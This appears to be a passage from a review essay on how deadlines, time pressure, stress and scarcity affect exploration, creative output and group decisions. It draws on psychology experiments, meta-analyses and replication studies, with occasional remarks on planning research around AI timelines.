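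Cautious choices are harder to attribute to a deadline when people face high uncertainty about everything at once, as they do when they have just entered a field or their field has just changed. That uncertainty may lead them to stick to more familiar problems even when they have years to spare.

### Hurrying more than the clock requires

A time limit can also affect people who have enough time. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave 295 students 18 puzzles from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of nine figures with one missing, and the student picks the missing figure from eight candidates. One group had no limit, another had 20 minutes and a third had 10.

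The 20-minute limit was loose, since students without a clock took 11.9 minutes on average and nearly all of them finished within 20. Yet students with the 20-minute limit took only 10.1 minutes on average and solved fewer puzzles, a standardised difference of 0.35. Working faster doesn't fully explain the errors, because students under a limit were less accurate even when they spent the same time on a puzzle.

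On average, the 20-minute group left half of their time unused, not much more than the 40% that students working at the unlimited group's pace would have left. Better evidence that they hurried needlessly is that they sped up and did worse when they had enough time to work at a comfortable pace.

Gonthier also asked students how they had solved each puzzle. An effective but slow method is to work out the missing figure before looking at the candidates. Students used it less under time pressure, though the difference from the group with no time limit was statistically clear only for the group with 10 minutes. They didn't replace it with the easier method of checking the candidates one by one. Gonthier thinks they mostly guessed more.

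The students may have been acting reasonably by saving time for the later puzzles, since they couldn't know how long those would take. Gonthier suggests telling people in advance that 95% of test-takers finish comfortably within the limit. If that advice removed the effect, it would show that people hurry because they misjudge how much time they need. If they still hurried, the countdown on the screen would be a more likely cause. The experiment did not test either explanation.

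Real searches for information show a similar loss, although the cause is harder to establish. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, asked 109 medical students and clinicians to answer 16 clinical questions from memory. The participants then answered them again using a medical search engine, with three, six or nine minutes for each search. When they felt they had more than enough time, searching raised their share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. When they felt they had too little, the share rose only from 31% to 41%, and they more often swapped a right answer for a wrong one.

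The researchers assigned the limits at random, but this comparison groups the answers by how rushed people said they felt. A hard question could make someone both feel rushed and get the answer wrong. So the results fit the idea that people search badly when they feel short of time, but they don't show that the feeling is the cause.

### Sticking with a known method

Bandit tasks offer a fixed list of options, but exploration in problem solving often means noticing that another method exists. Abraham Luchins studied this in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about water jars. In one puzzle, three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solver fills the largest jar, pours off 21 once and then pours off 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The routine still works, but it is simpler to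 fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Many people missed this shortcut, while people who had not practised the routine usually found it.

Luchins also presented the puzzles to schoolchildren as a speed test, and they relied on the routine even more. This can be reasonable, since the routine takes only two extra pours and a child who stops to look for a shortcut may not find one. But Luchins included a puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, which the simple method can solve and the routine can't. A child who kept trying the routine on that puzzle lost time.

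Adults also fall back on routines when they are short of time. Wu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Betsch and colleagues in which people under time pressure were more likely to repeat what they had done before, even when this led to more serious errors. A research team might similarly keep running a standard analysis after its question has changed. But unlike the children in a speed test, a researcher can ask a colleague or come back to the problem the next morning.

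One explanation is that people under stress take in less information. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed experiments on emotion and performance, and proposed that people use a narrower range of cues as they become more aroused. They tend to drop the cues least central to the task first. Moderate arousal can therefore help with a simple task by cutting out distractions, while stronger arousal makes people miss cues they need. The same amount of arousal would do more harm in a complex task, where more of the cues matter.

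Easterbrook's proposal fits the water-jar results, since the shortcut is easy to see for anyone who looks at the numbers afresh. However, Luchins did not measure arousal, and a calm child who wanted to be quick could also have kept to the routine. It is also hard to predict which cues will be peripheral in an open-ended research problem, because an odd result that looks like a distraction may later turn out to be the main finding.

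### Rewards for speed and for results

Deadlines at work usually come with rewards or penalties. Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, studied such rewards in a commercial escape room, where teams have an hour to solve a chain of puzzles. The customers didn't know they were in an experiment. Some teams could earn a bonus of about €10 per person for finishing within 45 minutes, and they were more than twice as likely to do so as teams without a bonus.

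The researchers also tried mentioning 45 minutes as an excellent time without offering money. This did not produce the improvement, so the improvement depended on the money. Part of the benefit may have come from better organisation. Student teams with a bonus reported more demand for leadership, and in another experiment with 281 customer teams, encouraging teams to choose a leader improved results by about as much as the bonus did.

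The researchers counted requests for hints to see whether the bonus made teams less willing to explore. A team could ask the staff for up to five hints without losing the bonus, so a team in a hurry had good reason to ask for them instead of looking for its own solution. The bonus significantly increased hint requests among student teams, whom the researchers had paid to take part, but not among customer teams. Pay for speed therefore seems to have reduced independent exploration only among people who were less interested in the puzzles to begin with. In another escape-room experiment, with more than 1,700 participants, Englmaier and colleagues again found that money improved results without making teams less willing to explore.

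This is encouraging for people who enjoy their work, but hints are a rough measure of exploration. A team can refuse every hint and still try only one idea. An escape room also has a solution that teams are meant to find within an hour, so a team never has to decide whether a puzzle is worth attempting.

The business game in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) is closer to a choice between research directions. It tests Manso's theory that the best way to encourage innovation is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. Players ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, setting its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best strategy was in the school district but required a quite different product,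 so a player who moved there without changing the recipe and price did worse at first.

All players had the same 20 periods, except that the game could end early for those under a threat of termination. The groups differed in how Ederer and Manso paid them:

| Payment | Players who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 periods only | 80% |
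| Last 10 periods only, but the game ends early if initial profits are low | 45% |
| The same threat, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

Players who earned a share of all profits mostly fine-tuned the old manager's recipe. In the first ten periods, they tried other locations half the time, compared with 80% for players whose pay depended only on the last ten periods. Players on a fixed wage explored a lot but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of players paid only for the last ten periods.

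The threat of termination cut the success rate from 80% to 45%. Players may have played safe for good reason rather than out of panic, because a player who explores and does badly may never reach the periods that pay. Compensation, which makes failure less costly, restored more than half of the loss. An early review can therefore discourage exploration even among people who are thinking clearly, and even when the stand's owner would profit from more of it.

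### From seconds to months

Unlike a bandit player, who chooses from a short list of options, sees each result immediately and can switch back freely, a scientist choosing a research direction has to invent some of the options, may wait a year for an ambiguous result and loses some expertise by switching. Bandit games also make players trade exploration against immediate reward. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* points out that people outside the laboratory often explore when there is no reward to give up, as when a scientist reads about a new method before deciding on a project.

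How much a person explores in a bandit game may not carry over to real projects, so it would be rash to use such a game to predict who will abandon a speculative one. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* found that people who explore more in one bandit game tend to explore more in others, but that this tendency is not linked to their answers on personality questionnaires.

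The horizon experiments are most useful outside the lab as evidence that people can adjust how much they explore. If students playing hundreds of quick games explore less when information loses its value, scientists with weeks to think can probably do so too. The students could see their horizon on the screen, but scientists would need a reasonable estimate of theirs.

The effects of speed apply less directly to choosing a research direction, because researchers have far longer than 400 milliseconds to decide. But months of work on a direction also involve thousands of small decisions, such as whether to open an unfamiliar paper or look into an odd result. People often make these quickly, and the experiments suggest that hurried people tend to favour whatever they did last time. A researcher could therefore choose an exploratory direction after careful thought and then explore very little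 while working on it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether such small choices have a large combined effect.

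## Experiments on creative output under time limits and stress

In experiments on creative output, people have to come up with options themselves, such as uses for a brick, rather than choose from a given set as in a bandit game. Researchers compare what people produce with more or less time, with or without a break, and under different kinds of stress. Creativity experiments are often small, so psychologists use meta-analyses to calculate an average effect across many studies.

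### How much extra time helps

*Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 57 results from 12 studies that compared people doing a creative task under a short time limit with people doing the same task under a longer limit or none. On average, people with more time scored 0.81 standard deviations higher. At that effect size, the average person with more time would outscore about 79% of people with less. People with more time scored higher in 47 of the 57 results and lower in seven.

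Eleven of the 12 studies used divergent thinking tests. The estimated gains from extra time were 0.89 for originality, 1.02 for fluency and 0.74 for flexibility, but only the gain in originality was statistically significant. The fluency results varied so much that the larger estimate could be due to chance, so the findings don't show that extra time helps originality more than fluency. The gain in originality may also be partly a gain in fluency, since five of the studies scored originality by how rare people's answers were, which favours people who give more answers.

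The gain also depended on whether people in the longer condition had a time limit. Those with a longer limit beat the short-limit group on fluency by 2.25 standard deviations, while those with no limit beat it by 0.10. For flexibility, the figures were 1.53 and 0.33. Paek, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues (2021), in *Is more time better for divergent thinking?*, found a similar pattern in 237 results from 22 studies. The average gain from more time was 0.67 standard deviations, with 0.90 in studies that compared different amounts of time and 0.49 in studies that compared having a limit with not having one.

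Perhaps people with no time limit stop early. Said-Metwaly and colleagues cite a proposal that people take the easiest ideas first and quit when finding more becomes hard. They also suggest that a limit may keep people focused on the task. Either way, a generous deadline might be better than none. But only three of the 12 studies set a limit for the group with more time, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways.

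The average gain was 2.40 in studies from outside the United States and 0.55 in American ones, but the first figure is based on only two studies, one Canadian and one German. Three unusually large results came from the same study, though removing any one of them barely changed the overall average. Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated seven of the 12 studies as weak in quality and none as strong.

Paek and colleagues also found that the gain slows as people get more time, so the same extra minutes matter more to someone who has two minutes than to someone who has 20. This is one reason to distinguish performance from productivity, as *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* recommends in a review of research on groups. If productivity means output per hour, a short session can be more productive than a long one even though the long one yields better work. A manager who wants many adequate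 ideas should therefore set a different time limit from one who needs a single excellent idea.

### Why later ideas are more original

People who list uses for a brick usually start with familiar ones, such as building a wall, because these come to mind quickly. They reach unusual uses only after the familiar ones run out. Psychologists have reported this pattern, called the serial order effect, since the 1950s. Said-Metwaly and colleagues use it to explain why longer time limits raise originality. They cite a 2012 study by Beaty and Silvia in which people produced ideas fastest in the first few minutes. The rate then dropped rapidly, while originality kept rising.

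A short time limit can therefore remove few ideas but many of the best ones. Suppose someone lists ten uses for an object in the first two minutes, one of them rare, and four more in the next two minutes, two of them rare. If they had stopped after two minutes, they would have lost 29% of their ideas but two-thirds of their rare ones.

Even a calm person who had to stop after two minutes would lose the same ideas. Comparing total scores can't separate this loss from any additional harm caused by pressure. To test for that harm, an experimenter could compare the first two minutes of work from people who expect to have two minutes with the first two minutes from people who expect ten. Additional harm is plausible, since the students in Gonthier's experiment solved puzzles less accurately under a time limit even when they spent the same time on each one. But each puzzle had one right answer,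 so the experiment did not test originality.

People who know time is short might also compensate by skipping the obvious ideas. Said-Metwaly and colleagues' second meta-analysis, of 38 studies, suggests people can do this to some extent. Telling people to be creative, instead of just asking for answers, raised originality by 0.83 standard deviations. The gain was 1.84 when people had no time limit but only 0.49 when they had one, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Asking for originality may therefore help less when people don't have time to look for it. The originality results showed signs of publication bias, so these gains may be too high.

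In research, a small variation on last year's experiment might be the equivalent of a familiar use for a brick. A group that picks its next project at the end of a one-hour meeting may choose only from ideas that everyone already had. A second meeting could prevent much of this loss, and it would take little time even for people who think they have only two years.

### What a break is worth

A tight deadline may also leave no time to put a problem aside. Incubation experiments typically compare people who work on a problem continuously with people who work for the same total time but take a break in the middle. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 195 results from 52 studies and found that a break improved performance by 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.25 to 0.53). The average person who took a break would do better than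 about 65% of those who did not.

The benefit of breaks was larger when people had seen misleading cues, which suggests that breaks help people let go of a wrong approach. A break might have helped the children who kept applying Luchins's water-jar routine to a puzzle it couldn't solve. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, found a larger benefit when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break. Divergent thinking tasks benefited more than insight problems did.

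If the average effect of breaks in laboratory experiments applies, a deadline that removed breaks but left working time unchanged would lower creative performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. More often, a deadline forces people to choose between a break and more work. The experiments don't show which is better, because participants who take a break usually lose no working time. But additional working time helps less and less, so a break probably becomes a better use of the next ten minutes the longer someone has been working.

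Someone in a hurry might prefer to switch to another project instead of resting, but the two meta-analyses disagree about whether this would work as well. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding tasks during the break reduced its benefit, while undemanding tasks were better than rest for word-based insight problems. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit did not depend on how demanding the task was. Reading an easy paper is therefore a safer way to spend a break than starting another proof.

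A researcher whose deadline is two years away loses the benefit of incubation only if they respond by working continuously on one problem. If they do this because they assume every hour of work is equally useful, they may be making a mistake even if their forecast is right.

### Mild pressure and severe pressure

In *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity*, a meta-analysis of 76 experiments, Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010) found that people who expected mild evaluation of their work were more creative than people in control conditions, while people who expected severe evaluation were less creative. Stress that people could not control did not increase creativity at any level, and creativity fell steadily as they had less control.

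The finding on evaluation therefore only weakly supports mild deadlines. A deadline may involve evaluation, as when a manager will inspect the result, but it may also be impossible to move. On this evidence, telling a team that a friendly colleague will look at its draft on Friday could help, but telling it that the date may change without warning could do harm.

Even the benefit of mild evaluation looks doubtful in newer work. Huang and Yu (2025), in *The double-edged sword of stress*, found that experimentally induced stress reduced creativity by 0.20 standard deviations on average. Social threats with one element, such as competition or being judged, raised creativity slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Threats that combined three elements significantly reduced creativity, so the curve has the same shape as in 2010.

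Huang and Yu found a larger loss in creativity, 0.45 standard deviations, from non-social stressors, including time pressure and physical stress. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. But time pressure reduced adults' creativity more than any other stressor did, so physical stress alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

Time pressure may affect creative output partly through mood. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Creative Performance* (Chatterjee, 2016) reports an experiment with 339 participants. Those who felt more time pressure had more negative feelings, but not fewer positive ones. Negative feelings helped explain the link between time pressure and judges' ratings of how novel and useful the ideas were, but not the link between time pressure and the number of ideas. People with more positive feelings produced more and better ideas. But Chatterjee measured moods rather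 than assigning them, so people may have felt good because their ideas were coming easily.

*Workplace duties or opportunities* (2013) offers another explanation for the conflicting results. It argues that heavy demands help creativity in people who are focused on what they might gain and harm it in people who are focused on avoiding failure. If so, the same deadline could have opposite effects on two colleagues. Deadlines might be especially harmful to the creativity of people who see their work mainly as preventing a disaster, as some alignment researchers do.

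### Small studies and missing results

These averages may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than studies without them.

Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) measured publication bias in a neighbouring field, creativity training. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* combined 844 results from 169 studies, 48 of them unpublished. The average benefit of training was 0.53 standard deviations before correction for publication bias and between 0.29 and 0.32 after it. Many of the studies also had flawed methods that probably inflated the average further, and methods had improved little over five decades.

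If the results of experiments on time limits were equally inflated, Paek and colleagues' average gain from more time would fall from 0.67 to about 0.4, and the benefit of a break would fall from 0.39 to between 0.21 and 0.24. These figures are only illustrative, because the bias could be larger or smaller here. Some developers of creativity courses test their own products and have a financial reason not to report failures. Researchers who vary the time limit on a brick task don't have that incentive, but they also often run small studies and may also find it hard to publish null results.

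Said-Metwaly and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the overall result and in fluency, but not in originality, though these signs could instead come from the one study with unusually large effects. All 12 studies in their analysis were published, and they had to leave out six others that didn't report enough statistics. The 12 appeared between 1971 and 2015, mostly before psychologists commonly preregistered studies by publishing their plan before collecting data. Without a published plan, a researcher who scores fluency, flexibility and originality can emphasise whichever turned out best.

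It is fairly safe to conclude that people produce more original ideas when they have more time, since later ideas tend to be more original than earlier ones (the serial order effect). The size of the gain is much less certain. Participants were mostly students working for minutes on tasks they had no reason to care about. Scientists can return to a question for months, and their expertise may bring unusual ideas to mind sooner or make standard ones harder to escape.

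### Groups in a hurry

Much research happens in groups, which can lose ideas in ways that individuals cannot. The psychologists Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed an attentional focus model of how time limits affect groups, extending Easterbrook's idea that arousal narrows an individual's attention. As time gets shorter, a group concentrates on whatever seems most important for finishing the task and spends less time on everything else, including social conversation. This helps at first because the group wastes less time. Beyond some point, though, members start to miss relevant information and drop conversation that was helping them coordinate.

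Karau and Kelly tested the model in 1992 by giving groups scarce, sufficient or abundant time for a task. Groups with sufficient time performed best, and groups socialised less when they had less time. The groups with scarce time may have done worse because they had fewer minutes to work, so their results don't prove that their attention narrowed. Lack of time is a less likely explanation for the poorer results of groups with abundant time, since they could have done everything the groups with sufficient time did. Perhaps they drifted off the task, which may be less of a risk for a person working alone.

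In a later review, *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004), Karau and Kelly still described research on time pressure in groups as a small body of work. Zhang and colleagues have since used the model in a survey of employees.

Hurried groups may also agree too soon. *Group interaction and group decision-making* reports an experiment in which groups had to choose a drug. The members' combined information favoured the right one, but each member's own information favoured a wrong one, either mildly or strongly. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when the initial consensus for the wrong drug was strong. Some groups received labels marking the information that only some members had. These groups shared more of it and made better decisions. A research team could easily do something similar by asking each member to start with something the others probably don't know.

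Some evidence on hurried groups is positive. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, notes that Kelly and Karau (1999) unexpectedly found that groups in a hurry tended to solve a similar task. The effect of time pressure may therefore depend on details such as what the members believe when they start.

People also differ in their need for closure, the wish to reach a quick, firm answer and avoid ambiguity. Psychologists often use time pressure to increase this need. In 2004, Antonio Chirumbolo and colleagues found that groups of people with a high need for closure were less creative than groups with a low need. A group that wants a quick answer may stop looking while it still has time to find more ideas.

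A time limit may also affect a group's later work. Kelly and Karau reported in 1993 that a group's first time limit set the pace for its later tasks. *Time matters in team performance* found that teams that met weekly kept their pace when they repeated a task, even if they had done a different one in between, but did not carry that pace over to the different task. A team that rushed its first paper might therefore rush the next one too, even with plenty of time, but plan a new experiment at a normal pace.

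Changing the time limit partway through can also be harmful. In two experiments described in *Task context changes*, an unexpected change in either the time available or the workload disrupted teams' pacing and made their work less creative. Teams that plan around AI timelines may face similar disruption if they revise their schedule every time a forecast changes. Reviewing the schedule on fixed dates could reduce the disruption, though the experiments did not test this.

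### When to stop generating ideas and start building

In *Ideation–Execution Transition in Product Development*, Kagan, Leider and Lovejoy (2018) tested how people should divide their time before a fixed deadline. They gave 118 people, mostly students, 20 minutes to build a structure from ten playing cards and ten paper clips. Participants earned more if the structure was taller or supported more coins.

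In the first phase, participants had plenty of materials to experiment with. In the second, they received exactly ten cards and ten clips and had to build the structure that would count. For three groups the experimenters imposed the moment of the switch, while a fourth group chose it for themselves:

| Switch to the final build | Participants whose structure failed | Average earnings | Average earnings without failures |
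|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed after 5 minutes | 4% | $5.17 | $5.39 |
| Imposed after 10 minutes | 13% | $6.28 | $7.24 |
| Imposed after 15 minutes | 23% | $5.38 | $6.95 |
| Chosen by the participant | 33% | $3.39 | $5.08 |

Average earnings did not differ significantly among the three imposed switching times. Switching later increased the risk of failure, but the structures that stood tended to be better than those of people who switched after five minutes. Switching early therefore suits someone who must have a working design. An organisation with many teams that needs only one excellent design might allow more time for ideas, though not necessarily the longest period, since the three best results all came from people who switched halfway.

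People who chose when to switch earned much less, averaging $3.39 compared with $5.64 for the three other groups combined. Their timing can't fully explain this, because they switched after 10.7 minutes on average, and people who had to switch after ten minutes did well. But they first tested a structure with coins almost three minutes later than the others. Across the four groups, people who tested earlier earned more, while those who tried more ideas did not. Kagan and colleagues estimate that the delay in testing accounts for about a third of the earnings gap.

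The researchers then tested three remedies with another 95 people, all of whom still chose when to switch. Advising participants to build and test early raised average earnings to $5.53, but the improvement was only marginally significant. Making them commit to a switching time before they started raised average earnings to $6.07. Requiring a working prototype worth at least $1 before the switch raised average earnings to $6.67, the highest of any condition. None of the three remedies significantly reduced the share of failures, so a cautious manager might still prefer to impose an early switch.

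People in Kagan and colleagues' experiment did better when they had less control, but this does not necessarily conflict with Byron and colleagues' finding that uncontrollable stress reduces creativity. Everyone had the same 20 minutes and could choose any design, so the imposed switch took away only the decision about when to stop exploring. The success of the prototype rule also suggests that people can keep even that decision if they have a concrete goal to reach first.

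The experiment also suggests that people under a deadline don't always explore too little. Participants who set their own schedule spent longer thinking or handling the materials before they tried anything, so they had less time to recover when a design collapsed. A researcher who reads for a year before running a first small experiment may be making the same mistake. The false starts in Carnehl and Schneider's model carry the opposite risk, which is looking for alternatives too late. An early test can reduce both risks if it is quick enough to leave time for a different idea.

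Building with cards differs from research in ways that favour early testing. Participants could see within seconds whether a structure held, and they earned nothing extra for an original design. Kagan and colleagues limit their conclusions to projects with a firm deadline, rising costs, a measurable result and one main decision-maker. They exclude a company's more speculative development projects with no firm launch date.

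## Scarcity mindset experiments and their replications

People under a time limit produce less original work partly because they have less time to find good ideas. In their 2013 book *Scarcity*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that having too little of something also changes how people think, even about matters unrelated to the shortage. If so, a researcher who feels short of time may overlook a promising research direction even with a free hour to consider it.

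### How scarcity is supposed to work

According to the theory, a shortage holds people's attention on the most pressing need. They use what they have carefully but neglect everything else, which Mullainathan and Shafir call tunnelling. Because they neglect future needs too, they borrow from the future on bad terms. The shortage also keeps occupying their minds, which leaves less capacity for reasoning and self-control. Psychologists call this loss a bandwidth tax.

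Suppose a researcher has a paper due on Friday. They write efficiently and cut every digression, which is the useful part of scarcity. They ignore a colleague's message about a better method, which is tunnelling. Leaving their code in a mess is borrowing, because it saves an hour now but adds two hours of work next month. On Thursday evening they make a careless hiring decision because the paper is still on their mind, which is the bandwidth tax.

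Mullainathan and Shafir think that lack of time and lack of money affect the mind in the same way. Busy people and poor people both have a limited budget, of hours or of money, and can borrow against the next one. But busy people can often drop commitments, whereas poor people still have to pay rent, so evidence about money is only indirect evidence about time.

### Games with too few guesses, shots or seconds

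Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir tested the theory in a 2012 paper, *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*. They ran five games in which "poor" players had a small budget and "rich" players had a large one. Seven years later, the same three researchers repeated all five in *An exercise in self-replication*. The original games had 56 to 143 players each, and the new ones had 876 to 1,439.

In the first game, players had a budget of guesses for solving word puzzles and then took a test of cognitive control, the ability to direct attention and resist automatic responses. In the second, called Angry Blueberries, they fired blueberries at seven targets on each level. Rich players had 15 shots per level and poor players had three. In the other three games, players had a small or large budget of seconds to guess popular answers to survey questions, as in the television show *Family Feud*.

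In the second, third and fourth games, some players could borrow shots or seconds from later rounds, usually with interest, when their budget for a round ran out. Each extra blueberry took two from the total budget.

| Result | Original: poor / rich | Replication: poor / rich |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive control score after the guessing game | 45.1 / 52.9 | 44.1 / 42.0 |
| Points per shot, without borrowing | 2.31 / 1.67 | 2.42 / 1.91 |
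| Share of shots borrowed | 24% / 2% | 20% / 3% |
| Share of seconds borrowed, first time game | 22% / 8% | 29% / 8% |
| Share of seconds borrowed, second time game | 27% / 3% | 26% / 7% |
| Gain from previews of later questions, in standard deviations | −0.04 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.15 |

Borrowing lowered the scores of players who had little time. In the first version of the time game, their average score was 0.60 standard deviations above the mean when they could not borrow, 0.08 above when they could borrow without interest, and 0.48 below when they could borrow only with interest. The replication produced almost the same pattern, and the scores of players with plenty of time changed little in either version. Interest can't explain the loss from free borrowing. Perhaps players used the extra seconds on questions whose obvious answers they had already given, when a new question would have earned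 them more points.

Of the 13 analyses in the original paper, nine replicated. Two gave much weaker results in the same direction, and two failed.

One of the findings that failed to replicate was that scarcity causes mental fatigue. Colin Camerer and colleagues had already tried to replicate it in 2018, as part of a project that tested the first study in each of a set of papers. They found no significant effect even after pooling two rounds of data, according to the entry on *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. In Shah and colleagues' own replication, the poor players did slightly better on the test than the rich ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that the rich players may have been more tired because they had made more guesses and completed more puzzles. Busy researchers don't get the benefit of a lighter workload, since being short of time usually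 means having more work.

### Over-borrowing without tunnelling

In September 2026, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan argued in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* that the Angry Blueberries result had replicated even though the original explanation for it was wrong. They reanalysed the data from both versions and found that the rules of the game could explain what Shah and colleagues had attributed to attention.

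In the original experiment, poor players typically aimed their first shot on a level for about 3.2 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for rich players. They also earned more points per shot, but the first shots on each level were the easiest because more targets were still standing. Players earned an average of 2.81 points on their first shot and 1.80 on their third, while rich players earned only 0.69 on their fifteenth. Poor players who could not borrow never took those late shots. In the large replication, the two groups did about equally well on the first three shots of each level, which both could take, so the extra aiming had not made the poor players more accurate.

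The borrowing result has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only after running out of shots with targets still standing, which happened on 45% of levels for poor players and 2% for rich players. When they had the chance, poor players borrowed 69% of the time and rich players borrowed every time. Borrowing was a bad deal for both groups. An extra shot late in a level usually earned less than two points, while the two shots needed to repay it would have earned a poor player about 4.6 points at their usual rate.

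Only 40% of the rich players had a chance to borrow, and those who did may have been unusual. So tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new experiment with 174 people in which rich and poor players had the same number of chances to neglect the future. On each of the first ten levels, players could spend shots on insurance against a drought that might destroy some of their points. Eight of the offers were worth buying and two were not. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, poor players should have passed up more of the good offers. They bought an average of 4.74 of the eight, and rich players bought 4.92, a difference too small to matter. Poor players also bought fewer of the bad offers. The researchers used Shah and colleagues' method rather than their preregistered analysis, so the result should be checked independently.

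The reanalysis also covered two of the three time games, with the same result. Players with less time more often had to decide whether to borrow, but they were no more likely to borrow each time.

A researcher whose weeks are always full has to decide almost every week whether to push work into the next one, while a colleague with some slack rarely does. Even if both postpone work equally often when they face that choice, the busy researcher will end up with far more postponed work. Leaving a free afternoon in the schedule may help the busy researcher more than a reminder about the consequences of postponing.

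The reanalysis also shows a benefit of scarcity. Since the supply of levels was unlimited, players could have earned the most per shot by firing once and moving on. Among those who couldn't borrow, poor players fired 2.5 shots per level and rich players fired 5.7. Having plenty of shots led people to stay too long on levels with little left to gain. A researcher with plenty of time might stay too long in an exhausted research direction for the same reason.

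### Do people short of time miss useful information?

Neglect is the part of the theory that matters most for exploration, and it has little support. Shah and colleagues tested it in their last game by showing some players previews of later questions. In the original experiment, the previews helped only players who had plenty of time, as if the others were too absorbed in the current question to use them. In the replication, which had 972 participants, the previews gave players with plenty of time only a small benefit that could have been due to chance.

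Evidence about money is mixed too. In an eye-tracking study by Brandon Tomm and Jiaying Zhao, which tho Pesch and colleagues discuss, people with a small meal budget spent more time looking at prices and less looking at information about a discount than people with a larger budget, but they were just as likely to ask for the discount. In another study, people were more likely to notice something unexpected, such as a gorilla in a video, just before payday, when money was tightest. Tunnelling should have made them less likely to notice it.

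A more direct test of time scarcity gave the result the theory predicts. Coglode's *Time Scarcity*, a summary for product designers, describes an experiment in which 90 people had either 10 or 40 minutes to solve 50 puzzles. Participants were informed on screen that they could save time by skipping certain questions worth no points. The people with 10 minutes were more likely to miss these messages, although they needed the time more. Tunnelling is one explanation, but they also had only 12 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48 for the others, so they would have read less of the screen whatever their state of mind.

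The idea that people work harder when time is short has better support. *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* reports experiments in which participants had to reach goals within a limited number of turns. Deadline pressure was defined as the work left divided by the turns left, and as it rose, people more often chose the option that took more effort. This is a sensible response to a deadline, and it doesn't show whether people also stopped noticing other things.

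### Twenty replications

For *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) chose 20 scarcity studies that cited the 2012 paper and could be run online, and repeated each with 2.5 times as many people as the original. Only four produced a significant effect. The effects were smaller than the originals in 80% of the studies and went in the opposite direction in 30%. In three of the four studies with significant effects, people thought about being short of money and then made a financial or consumer decision.

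In a correction the next year, O'Donnell and colleagues withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original ones, and ran it again. They also fixed errors in their analysis of two other studies, which barely changed the results. They acknowledged that two of the 20 original findings had never been significant. Excluding those two, still only four of 18 findings (22%) replicated.

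Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and Zhao, who had pointed out the analysis errors, also published a critical letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). The audit is not enough to dismiss the whole theory, because many of the audit's experiments used brief reminders of scarcity, such as asking people to recall a time when they lacked something. Spending five minutes remembering a busy week is different from facing three deadlines tomorrow. However, many of the original claims also rested on such reminders.

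The audit included very little research on time scarcity. FORRT's entry lists 17 of the original papers, and only one, *Eliciting Time versus Money* (2017), has time scarcity in its title. It was not among the four successes.

Another finding that failed to replicate is directly relevant to exploration. In a 2015 paper by Meng Zhu and Rebecca Ratner, which Antonoplis and Chen describe, people preferred their favourite product more strongly when only a few of each product were available. Zhu and Ratner proposed that scarcity feels threatening and that the resulting arousal makes preferences more extreme. If a shortage of time had the same effect, people would stick to their favourite research direction even when trying another would be worthwhile. But the failed replication makes the finding weak evidence that they would do so.

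### Scarcity and intelligence

Mullainathan and Shafir base their most striking claim about mental capacity on an experiment they ran with Zhao at a New Jersey shopping mall. They asked people to imagine a car repair costing either $300 or $3,000, then gave them puzzles from Raven's matrices, the intelligence test Gonthier used to study time limits. Poorer people did worse after imagining the expensive repair, by 13 to 14 IQ points according to the book. Richer people did equally well in both cases. In *Replicating scarcity*, Collins (2022) argues that an effect this large was never believable. The audit repeated one version of the experiment and found no significant effect.

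Studies of real money shortages give a fairer test. In the best known, Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on cognitive tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it. The difference was about as large as the effect of losing a night's sleep. But preparing for a harvest is hard work, and the farmers may have done worse because that work left them tired or stressed.

Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, combined 26 results from 14 studies with a total of 30,341 people. Each study was either an experiment or a comparison of people before and after they received money. On average, people with more money performed better cognitively by 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.18), which is about one point on an IQ scale.

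Szecsi and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. The overall Bayes factor was 1.35, which is almost no evidence either way. It was 8.08 for studies of unconditional cash payments, moderate evidence that money helps, and 0.18 for studies around payday, moderate evidence against an effect. These results changed with the choice of analysis.

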